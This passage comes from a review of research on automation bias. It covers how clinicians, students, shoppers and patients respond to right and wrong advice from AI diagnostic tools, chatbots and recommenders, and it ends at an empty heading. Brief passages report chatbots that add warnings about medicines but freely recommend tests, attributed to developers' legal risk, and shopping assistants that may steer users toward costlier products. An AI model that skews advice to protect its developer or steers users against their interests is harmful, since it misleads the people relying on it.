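Wrong advice from people may have the same effects. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Students and radiographers reading X-rays

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Each participant received three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, chosen at random from 21, and said whether they showed an injury or other abnormality. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced an AI model, followed by the model's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage, and could change their answers.

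These were real errors by the model, which had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. In one case it gave a wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

When the model was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the radiographers' fell by 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 points among the students and 14.7 among the radiographers. The students said the model's diagnosis had changed their answer 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the radiographers, but they gained slightly less from good advice and lost more from bad advice.

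The evidence for this is weak. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant under any condition, and the results for wrong advice are based on 53 final decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. The "before" and "after" figures also measure slightly different things, because participants gave their first answers for each image separately and their final answer for the whole examination, and a fracture may not be visible from every angle. In addition, 43% of participants used a mobile phone, which is not how hospitals normally read X-rays.

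### Doctors and students diagnosing ear infections

The largest of these experiments seems at first to show that wrong advice does not mislead doctors with long experience. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, gave 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors 21 photographs of eardrums. Each showed a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum or an acute infection. Participants diagnosed all 21 on their own, then again in a new order with diagnoses from an invented AI system, which was wrong on three.

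Accuracy rose from 64% to 75% overall. But on the three photographs with wrong advice, the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, from 56% to 36%, the largest drop of any group. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that these doctors benefited from the system and were not misled by its errors. The students' accuracy fell by 18 points from a lower starting point, so they lost about half of their accuracy, while the most experienced doctors lost just over a third.

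The claim seems to come from a ratio that the researchers call automation bias. Judging by their counts, this appears to be the number of right answers people gave up after wrong advice divided by the number they kept. Across all participants, that is 174 divided by 148, or about 1.2. The most experienced doctors scored 0.9, lower than the other groups, but they still gave up nearly half of their initial right answers after wrong advice.

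A second ratio appears to compare the wrong answers people kept despite right advice with those they corrected. The last two columns below show each group's relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, estimated from the two ratios.

| Clinical experience | People | Accuracy alone on the three photographs | Accuracy with wrong advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice |
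|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35% | 17% | about 42% | about 48% |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 40% | 24% | about 45% | about 50% |
| 6–10 years | 74 | 42% | 27% | about 48% | about 57% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 56% | 36% | about 53% | about 60% |

Both columns rise with experience, so the senior doctors were better at taking good advice and at refusing bad advice. The two figures add up to about 90% for the students and just over 110% for the most experienced doctors, where 100% would mean no discernment.

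Participants probably had some discernment, although the total for all of them together is 97%, which on its own suggests none. The three photographs were harder than the rest, with 41% accuracy before any advice compared with 67% on the other 18. Many of the right first answers to these three may have been guesses, which people give up easily. Some people also changed their answers for no apparent reason. When the AI agreed with a right first answer, 9% of second answers were still wrong.

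All four groups saw the same photographs, so the difficulty of the images can't by itself explain why experienced clinicians did better. But three photographs cover few of the errors that software could make, and one unusual image could change the results.

The invented system was right 86% of the time, and none of the groups did as well. With its help, the most experienced doctors reached 80% and the students 74%. Like the weak checker in the worked example at the start, the groups overrode right advice more often than they corrected wrong advice.

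### Trainees and trained clinicians assessing autism

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest difference between juniors and seniors, but it is based on the fewest decisions. In this preprint, 21 clinicians read notes from real cases and decided whether to refer the children for an autism evaluation. Ten were still in medical training and 11 had completed it. Each read four cases, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviours, linked them to the official diagnostic criteria and suggested a conclusion.

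When the software was wrong, the trainees never made the right decision, while the trained clinicians did 66.67% of the time. When it was right, the trainees did slightly better than the clinicians, at 68.75% compared with 56.25%. Leroy and colleagues conclude that expertise protects clinicians from automation bias but can make them rely too much on their own judgment.

The statistical test for this reversal was significant, but the trainees made only four decisions on wrong advice and rejected none of it, while the trained clinicians made six and rejected it in four. The trainees rejected right advice in five of 16 decisions. If they had rejected wrong advice at random at the same rate, they would still have followed all four wrong suggestions more than a fifth of the time. The trained clinicians seemed more sceptical of right advice, but this difference is equally uncertain, because they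 followed it in nine of 16 decisions (56.25%) and the trainees in 11 of 16 (68.75%).

In one of the two cases with wrong advice, the researchers had failed to delete a sentence from the notes stating that the child, whom they called River, had autism. The software suggested that River did not. Both trainees who saw this suggestion made the wrong decision, although the answer was in the notes. Of the four trainees who read the notes without the suggestion, three were right. This looks like a clear case of automation bias, but it involves only six people. The trained clinicians showed the opposite pattern on the same case, with two of four right when they saw the wrong suggestion and neither of two right without it.

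In the autism study, trained clinicians made less use of correct advice than trainees did, but in the eardrum study, senior doctors made more use of it than less senior ones. The eardrum study deserves much more weight because its participants made 4,662 decisions with correct advice, compared with 32 in the autism study.

### Dermatologists and a language model that cites sources

The software in those experiments gave a category or a short conclusion. Language models can also present evidence for their answers, which should make mistakes easier to find. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians. Three were still in specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after completing it.

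Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After answering each one, the physician saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and uses a language model to answer from the passages it finds. They then judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and could change their own answer.

The physicians' accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI advice. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. They switched to right advice in 64.3% of the cases where their first answer was wrong (relative AI reliance), and kept a right first answer in 64.6% of the cases where the advice was wrong (relative self-reliance).

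The sum of the two, about 129%, indicates more discernment than the 114% in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, which came mostly from lay people, or the 97% in the eardrum study. But the tasks differ too much to attribute the difference to the physicians' training. The physicians would still have done better by always copying CORA. The published counts imply that it was right in 87.5% of the decisions, five percentage points more than the physicians achieved with its help.

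The citations strongly affected when physicians changed their minds. The table covers only cases where either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's answer when it was right | Gave up their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
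| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they were 43 percentage points more likely to accept correct advice and 57 points more likely to abandon a correct answer for an incorrect one.

In these cases, physicians found at least one supporting passage for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Finding support was therefore weak evidence that an answer was right, and it gave physicians some reason to be more willing to accept it.

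Physicians who thought a passage supported a wrong answer had misjudged the evidence, since no passage can prove a wrong answer correct. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage may cover the right disease or drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. To notice that the fact is missing, a physician has to know what evidence is needed, and that may be almost as hard as answering the question unaided.

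The experiment doesn't prove that citations caused the physicians to change their answers, because the researchers didn't randomise how well the passages supported CORA's answer. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing that answer, so those who already found it convincing may have judged the citations more generously. Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether the citations did more good than harm overall. Some of the rise in accuracy may have come from thinking about each question twice. The most worrying figure, 65.2%, is based on 23 decisions.

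Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, errors planted in a language model's advice misled even physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy.

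### From juniors to people with no training

Even the least experienced people in these studies had some medical education, so the studies compare levels of training and can't show the effect of having none. The "inexperienced" radiologists in the mammogram study had an average of 2.8 years' experience, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). The medical students in the eardrum study had completed a course on diseases of the ear, nose and throat.

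People without medical training would presumably catch fewer errors in AI advice on medical images than clinicians do. A patient looking at a mammogram usually has no initial judgement to hold to, and wouldn't recognise the features that show a suggestion to be wrong. In the mammogram, X-ray and eardrum studies, the least experienced clinicians were also the least accurate when the advice was wrong, and there is no obvious reason why this trend wouldn't extend to people with no training.

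But people who catch fewer errors don't necessarily make worse decisions. Someone who knows nothing about eardrums and copies the software would have scored 86% in the Swedish study, higher than the average for doctors with at least 11 years' experience. Copying would probably also have beaten the inexperienced radiologists on the last 40 mammograms. People with a little knowledge can override the software with their own opinions, which are often wrong. Copying is only as accurate as the software, however, and would have scored 57% with a model as poor as the one in the X-ray study.

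The studies don't show how willing a patient would be to follow an app, since junior doctors defer partly because of their job. They work under supervision, expect others to know more than they do and have reason to worry about contradicting a system that their hospital chose. A patient at home has none of these pressures, and may reject advice because it is unwelcome or expensive.

Patients and doctors also know different things. Every participant in the eardrum study read the same sentence about an 18-month-old boy with earache and a cold. His parent would know whether he had slept, what medicine he had taken and how he behaved during his last infection. Some of these facts could reveal that a recommendation is wrong, even to someone who can't interpret the photograph. Giving everyone the same information isolated the effect of experience but removed the main advantage an untrained user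 might have.

The studies also don't identify why experience helps. Senior clinicians have seen more cases, but they may also be more confident and more used to taking responsibility for disagreeing. The aneurysm results tentatively suggest that knowledge of the images is only part of the explanation. Experience made no detectable difference among the bail judges, perhaps because they get poorer feedback than radiologists, who may have a biopsy or a later scan to learn from.

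Clinicians may even lose some of the skill they have gained. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the kind of patients they saw could explain the drop. If the loss of skill is real, senior clinicians who learned to read images before AI arrived may be better at catching its errors than those who have always worked with it.

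## Shoppers and patients advised by apps and chatbots

Shoppers and patients usually know less than an expert about products or diseases, but more about themselves. A shopper knows how much noise she will tolerate from a vacuum cleaner, and a patient knows when his headache began. The software lacks such facts unless people supply them or their past behaviour reveals them. Shoppers and patients also live with the results, unlike the crowd workers who predicted whether strangers would reoffend. Both advantages should help them catch bad recommendations, but the evidence that they do is limited.

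### Product recommendations

A recommended product may be a poor choice for everyone, because an equally good one is cheaper, or a poor choice only for the shopper who sees the recommendation. Anyone can find a cheaper equivalent by comparing prices and specifications, but only the shopper knows whether a vacuum cleaner would be too loud for her.

Banker and Khetani's *Algorithm Overdependence* (2019) reports five experiments in which consumers followed even inferior recommendations from an algorithm. The paper attributes this to consumers' belief that algorithms have more expertise about the products. Earlier researchers had mostly worried about the opposite mistake, that people would reject good algorithmic advice and trust their intuition.

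The experiments are evidence that consumers rely too much on recommendations. To judge how well consumers tell good recommendations from bad, we also need to know how often they follow the good ones.

Retailers can exploit shoppers' over-reliance on recommendations. *Personalized online product recommendations may be more deceptive than they seem* (UBC News, 2018) reports that researchers at the UBC Sauder School of Business found that biased recommendations can lead shoppers to buy lower-quality products. Online shops typically list the products they are promoting first.

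Shoppers seldom find out that they made this mistake. Someone who buys the recommended kettle never uses the one she passed over, so she can't compare how long they last. If hers works, she will probably be satisfied, even if the other was better and cost less. If it breaks after a year, she may have been unlucky with a good model. Reviews help, but few reviewers have owned both kettles, and she can't look up a product that the site never showed her.

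Researchers can avoid this problem by finding out what each person wants before showing any recommendations. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) asked about people's preferences, then gave them choices with recommendations from personalised algorithms. When the algorithm served only the user's interests, people chose options with a higher expected value. The UK government's *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice* measured how close people's choices came to their top-scoring product. Better recommendations can therefore lead to better choices, but this could happen even if people followed every algorithm equally readily and never noticed which ones served their interests.

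Conversational shopping assistants may make bias harder to notice. An article in ProMarket warns that they can steer people towards more expensive products that are no better, and that consumers can't easily detect this because no single piece of advice has to be false. Suppose an assistant chooses between two equally good products and picks the more expensive one 70% of the time. Someone who buys five things through it has about a 53% chance of getting the more expensive product at least four times. An unbiased assistant would produce the same result 19% of the time, so even a shopper who kept a record would have little evidence of bias.

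People also seem to compare less when they shop with a chatbot. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) in which people researched consumer products with either a language model or an ordinary search engine. Those with the language model tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where accuracy was low. In a 2025 experiment by Kaiser and colleagues, people used either ChatGPT or Google to look for the best of several options. ChatGPT users visited fewer websites but did no worse. Checking less saves time if the first answer is good, but shoppers who never compare can't tell whether it is.

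### The Oxford trial

A patient using a chatbot has to describe the problem as well as decide whether to accept the advice. A bail score is based on court records and a mammogram system uses the image, but a chatbot's only information about the patient is what the patient types.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people use chatbots to make medical decisions. They and a group of doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. They then asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having such a problem at home and decide what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members used any source they liked.

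When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

The two results have different causes. When identifying conditions, the chatbots alone scored only about 5 percentage points below perfect, and the score fell by at least another 60 points when people used them. When choosing an action, the chatbots alone scored 44 points below perfect, and the score fell by at least another 12 when people used them. Even a patient who described everything perfectly and followed the chatbot's advice exactly would have chosen wrongly more than four times in ten. The choice of action also matters more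 to the patient, since someone who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to have named the disease.

### Facts, answers and recognition

To benefit from the chatbot, a patient has to supply the relevant facts, the chatbot has to give the right answer, and the patient has to recognise it. If we ignore people who would have been right anyway, the chance of success is:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{facts}) \times P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{facts}) \times P(\text{recognition} \mid \text{right answer})$$

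If each of the three steps worked 70% of the time, the patient would succeed 34% of the time. These figures are invented, and other combinations would give the same total, so we can't tell from the headline results how much each step contributed to the failures. But there is evidence of failure at all three.

Many participants left out facts, and the University of Oxford (2026) reports that they often didn't know what information the chatbots needed. The car-parts merchants who adjusted demand forecasts also put private information into an algorithm, and did so profitably, but they knew that a supplier's sales figures mattered. A patient may not realise that it matters whether a headache came on suddenly or over several hours, which a doctor would ask about. If the patient doesn't mention it and the chatbot doesn't ask, the advice may be reasonable for the headache described but dangerous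 for the one the patient has. Following that advice counts as over-reliance, though the error began with the patient's description.

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that the chatbots sometimes gave false information and that slight changes in wording could dramatically change their advice. Dudley-Nicholson describes two men who asked a chatbot about a brain bleed in *Not a real doctor*. One was urgently advised to seek medical attention, while the other was told to rest in a quiet room.

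Chatbot advice that changes with a patient's wording isn't always faulty. Bean and colleagues give the examples of saying that a headache developed "suddenly" or that someone had returned from Saudi Arabia. Either detail could change a doctor's mind too. Patients may not realize that their choice of phrase conveys an important medical fact, so even an expert reading the conversation may find it hard to say whether the patient or the chatbot was at fault.

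Finally, some people failed to recognise the right answer when a chatbot gave it to them. The chatbots often mixed good recommendations with poor ones, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* adds that some misunderstood the advice or ignored it. The radiologists also had to recognise the right answer when software suggested a category for a mammogram, but a patient may have several suggestions to weigh and no training in how to do it. Ignoring good advice is under-reliance, so telling these participants to be more sceptical wouldn't have helped.

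### Older models and imagined symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024. Much more capable models have since replaced them, and the trial can't show how well people would do with those.

A newer model could clearly improve on 56.3% for the choice of action. For identifying conditions, the older models already had most of the medical knowledge they needed, so a newer one would have to improve the conversation by asking for missing facts and making its main recommendation clear. Higher exam scores wouldn't be evidence of that improvement, since Bean and colleagues found that neither medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted how the chatbots would fail with real people. Simulated patients are probably too helpful, because real participants often left out facts that a scripted program would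 have supplied.

The participants weren't ill, which could bias the results in either direction. Someone in pain has more reason to read the reply carefully and to ask again if it doesn't make sense. They can also answer a follow-up question about how the pain feels, whereas a participant knows only what the scenario provides. On the other hand, the participants had a written account of the case, while a real patient has to work out which recent symptoms are related to the problem and may leave out even more than the participants did. Fear could also make people cling to the most reassuring of several answers.

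Members of the control group could search online, so the comparison shows that these chatbots added nothing to what people could already find or work out for themselves.

### Who checks a chatbot's answer

Patients can check a chatbot's answer against other sources, but many people don't, even when it takes one click. Yazan and colleagues studied this with 199 people recruited online, using six multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more, press a button for a web search, or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

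Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended largely on habit. Eighty-two people checked all six questions on ordinary websites, and 63 checked none. People were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. Those who trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere, and people used ordinary websites somewhat more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

The table shows which characteristics were associated with a correct final answer. Each figure is the factor by which the odds of being correct change when a characteristic rises by one standard deviation, calculated from the study's regression coefficients. The odds are the chance of being correct divided by the chance of being wrong. An asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

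| Characteristic | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.72 | 0.69 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.21 | 2.48 |
| Familiarity with the topic | 1.42 | 0.64 |
| Familiarity with AI terms | 0.86* | 1.51 |
| Number of visits to other AI tools | 1.70 | 1.12* |
| Number of visits to other websites | 0.87* | 1.08* |

Trusting the chatbot helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, as one would expect if trust affects only how willing people are to follow its advice. Doubting the chatbot's ability to answer a question had the opposite effect. People who felt familiar with the topic were more likely to accept wrong answers, perhaps because they knew enough to find an answer plausible but not enough to see the error.

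Familiarity with AI terms, such as "token" and "hallucination", is the only characteristic in the table that seems to be associated with better judgement. People more familiar with these terms gave more right answers when the chatbot was wrong, and did not clearly give fewer when it was right. They didn't check more often, so they may have been better at evaluating what they found. But Yazan and colleagues asked people to rate their own familiarity, and a general interest in facts could explain both a high rating and a high score.

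It is also unclear whether trust was a cause or an effect, because participants rated it after the task. Someone who had noticed several of the chatbot's errors would probably report less trust in chatbots. Similarly, participants rated how hard a question was for the chatbot after they had answered it and decided whether to believe the chatbot.

Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting another AI tool, because people who did so were more accurate overall. The benefit was clear only when the first chatbot was right, so a second tool may be more useful for confirming correct answers than for catching wrong ones. People who generally consulted more AI tools did better, but individuals did no better on questions where they consulted more tools than they usually did. People who use several tools may therefore be more accurate for reasons other than the tools.

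More surprisingly, visiting other websites didn't help. This is probably because, for each question, the researchers had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from search results, so anyone who searched was likely to find pages repeating the same mistake. Searching should work better against an error that the chatbot has invented, such as a dose that appears on no medical website.

Yazan and colleagues describe a medical experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which web searches made people less likely to agree blindly with an AI system and improved their accuracy. Yet people who had the system searched less and were less accurate overall than people who had no AI. Having an answer from the start may have discouraged searches that would have helped them more.

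The 199 participants may not be typical, because most people left the survey when they learned they had to install the extension. Half the questions also received wrong answers, a far higher share than most users would encounter, and questions such as how many plant species Colombia has did not affect anyone's health.

### Asking a chatbot before seeing the doctor

Patients in the Oxford trial had only the chatbot or another source of their choice, but many real patients go on to see a doctor. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied patients who do, at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, over a month in the summer of 2025. When patients booked an appointment online, the hospital sent a random subset a link to a medical chatbot. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits to the same group of doctors by patients with and without access to the chatbot.

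Patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had a link. Even so, offering it reduced the share of all visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a level of about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. If the offer made no difference to people who ignored it, the whole effect came from those who used the chatbot:

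$$\frac{-4.6}{0.171} \approx -27 \text{ percentage points} \qquad \frac{2.7}{0.171} \approx +16 \text{ percentage points}$$

These changes match the chatbot's advice. It added a warning 87.6% of the time when it discussed antibiotics, and 69.7% of the time when it discussed other medicines, excluding traditional Chinese medicine. It recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time when it discussed them. It also brought up medicines in 58.9% of its replies, though patients mentioned them in only 11.4% of their messages.

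Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to legal risk. A developer might be liable for harm from a medicine that its chatbot recommended, but the patient and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary test. This explanation is plausible, though good medical reasons for caution could also explain some of the pattern. When the researchers gave the patients' opening messages to six other language models, every model recommended tests much more freely than medicines. However, the share of medicine mentions that were recommendations without a warning ranged from 10% to 56% across the models. This variation suggests that developers' choices matter, since the medical evidence was the same for all of them.

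The study doesn't measure whether patients could tell good advice from bad, because nobody judged which prescriptions and tests each patient needed. Doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been useful. Patients with access were about 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. That result is only marginally significant, and it could mean they recovered sooner or just felt less need for another visit.

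A doctor also decided whether to act on the chatbot's advice. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere, and largely absent among those who stressed their own authority. Even the more open doctors may have dismissed suggestions they thought were poor.

Some patients seem to have used the chatbot to check the doctor's advice. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with access to the chatbot said they intended to comply fully with that advice, compared with about 90% of the others. However, only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those with access were less likely to answer. Hospital records showed no difference between the groups in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests. Healthcare is what economists call a credence good, meaning that buyers can't easily judge its quality even afterwards.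 A patient who recovers doesn't know whether the medicine was necessary, so patients have little opportunity to learn whether the chatbot or the doctor gives better advice.

### What a patient can check without medical knowledge

Patients are the best judges of whether the chatbot has the facts about them right. They can check its reply for their age, allergies, other medicines and the timing of their symptoms, and correct anything missing or wrong. They can also ask what further information would change the advice, so that the chatbot does some of the questioning a doctor would. This is a reasonable response to the omissions in the Oxford trial, but the trial didn't test it.

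A patient can open the sources that a chatbot cites and check who published them, whether they concern the same condition, and whether they contain the claim. A dead link or an irrelevant page is a good reason to discount the answer. A page that seems to support the answer is a much weaker reason to trust it, since even the dermatologists who checked a language model's citations often found support for its wrong answers. General searching can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true.

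A patient can test whether a chatbot's answer is stable by asking the same question in different words in a new conversation. If one reply recommends rest and another the emergency department, at least one is wrong or the two descriptions differed in some important way. Comparing the descriptions may reveal which detail mattered. If the replies agree, the patient has learned less, because a chatbot can repeat the same mistake.

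A second opinion is more useful when it comes from a source that makes different mistakes. Suppose two advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 49 of 58 cases, or about 84%. If they always make the same errors, they are still right only 70% of the time when they agree. Two chatbots trained on similar text probably share more errors than a chatbot and a pharmacist do. In the Chinese study, a patient who asked any of the other six models about a test would usually have received the same unreserved recommendation.

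When two answers disagree about urgency, a patient who doesn't know which is right can act sensibly by comparing how bad each mistake would be. If missing an emergency would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, the trip is worthwhile whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 1%. The man whose chatbot recommended a quiet room would have had reason enough to go if he had received a second answer with advice to get help.

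## What training changes

Organisations often respond to over-reliance by training people, but courses teach different things. Some may cover the subject of the decision, such as how to read a mammogram. Others may explain how the tool works and where it fails, or let people practise on cases it gets wrong. A course could also teach people which facts missing from the software are worth acting on.

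A good course should lead people to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Rejecting even slightly more right advice can cancel out the benefit, because good software is right far more often than wrong. Many trials measure only one of these rejection rates, or neither.

### Training in the subject

Most evidence on subject training comes from comparing people who already differ in experience, like the doctors and students who diagnosed ear infections. The most senior doctors were best at judging the advice, but their years of practice also gave them confidence and feedback that a course might not.

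*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutoring decisions made by tutors with those made by paid participants recruited online through Prolific. When both groups saw only the AI's answer and it was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the Prolific participants 75.5%. The groups did not differ significantly when they had no AI suggestions or when the AI gave its reasoning. The tutors therefore seem to have been less easily swayed by an answer given without reasoning, and adding the reasoning may have removed that advantage. But these figures don't show how often each group rejected correct advice, so the tutors may simply have been more sceptical of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong.

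### Short lessons in how the tool works

Early trials of short lessons for laypeople were fairly encouraging. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) tested several tutorials on machine learning. An interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task, but the tutorials made no difference to those who were bad at it. People who learn that a model can fail still need some way to recognize its errors.

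*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The students then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

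| | General introduction | Longer lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| Right advice rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The lesson made people about 18 percentage points more likely to reject correct recommendations but only 7 points more likely to reject wrong ones, and the smaller increase could easily be due to chance. With a tool that was wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, the same changes would lead people to reject about 7 more wrong recommendations and 159 more correct ones.

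Across both groups, students rejected 69 wrong recommendations but found the right answer to the puzzle in only 22 of those cases. Students who took longer to decide tended to reject more wrong recommendations but also more right ones, so encouraging people to slow down might have the same drawback as the lesson.

The study had 36 students, so its estimates are rough, and the longer text took an average of only 4.3 minutes to read. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. A short lesson may therefore help in some settings, but the two studies used different AI systems and don't establish which settings.

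People can also feel better informed without becoming better at checking. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of a language model being trained rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. Neither result measures whether people could identify a wrong answer. Puppart and Aru's students also said they had learned how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they then rejected more of its correct answers.

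Lessons may be more useful for deciding when to consult a chatbot. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues gave Australian adults without a university education a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both lessons made people less inclined to ask it about higher-risk problems but didn't change their intentions for lower-risk ones. The effect was more selective than a general loss of trust, but the trial measured only what people said they would do. It also doesn't show whether someone who stops asking ChatGPT about chest pain calls a doctor instead.

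A general warning is the easiest kind of training to give, and probably the least useful. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it.

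### Trained physicians given faulty advice

Physicians who have had much longer training can still be misled. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025. All 44 participants were physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), sets a lower minimum of 10 hours but requires hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating answers.

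Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional medical resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered its unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The errors were meant to be subtle but clinically important, and ones a trained doctor should be able to identify. The cases came in random order so that the physicians could not predict where the errors would appear.

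In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
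| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three had faulty advice. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss on the faulty cases was twice the average, or about 28 points for the reasoning score and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. The loss on those cases could be smaller, because a physician who noticed one error may have become too suspicious of good advice in other cases.

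Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the physicians in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those who didn't presumably lost nothing, so the faulty advice must have done more harm to those who read it than the averages suggest.

The trial is good evidence that automation bias can persist after 20 hours of training, but it can't show how much the training reduced the bias, because it had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have lost 28 points, in which case the course halved the loss, or the same 14 as the trained physicians, in which case it had no effect. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether physicians given the faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone.

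An earlier trial by the same group suggests that trained physicians can gain a lot from good advice. LUMS, the university in Lahore, reports that physicians using GPT-4o scored 71%, compared with 43% for those using conventional resources. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which appears to describe the same trial, says all participants had been trained in AI, so here too nobody can separate the effect of the course from that of the software. The American physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues gained only two points from GPT-4. The course might explain part of the difference, but the Pakistani physicians also started from a much lower score and had more room to improve.

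Similar doubts apply to students. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot. They did not reliably tell when its influence was helpful and when it was harmful. A follow-up to the Pakistani trial gave trained physicians warning signals alongside the advice, which is a change to the tool rather than to the training.

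### Practice with the tool's mistakes

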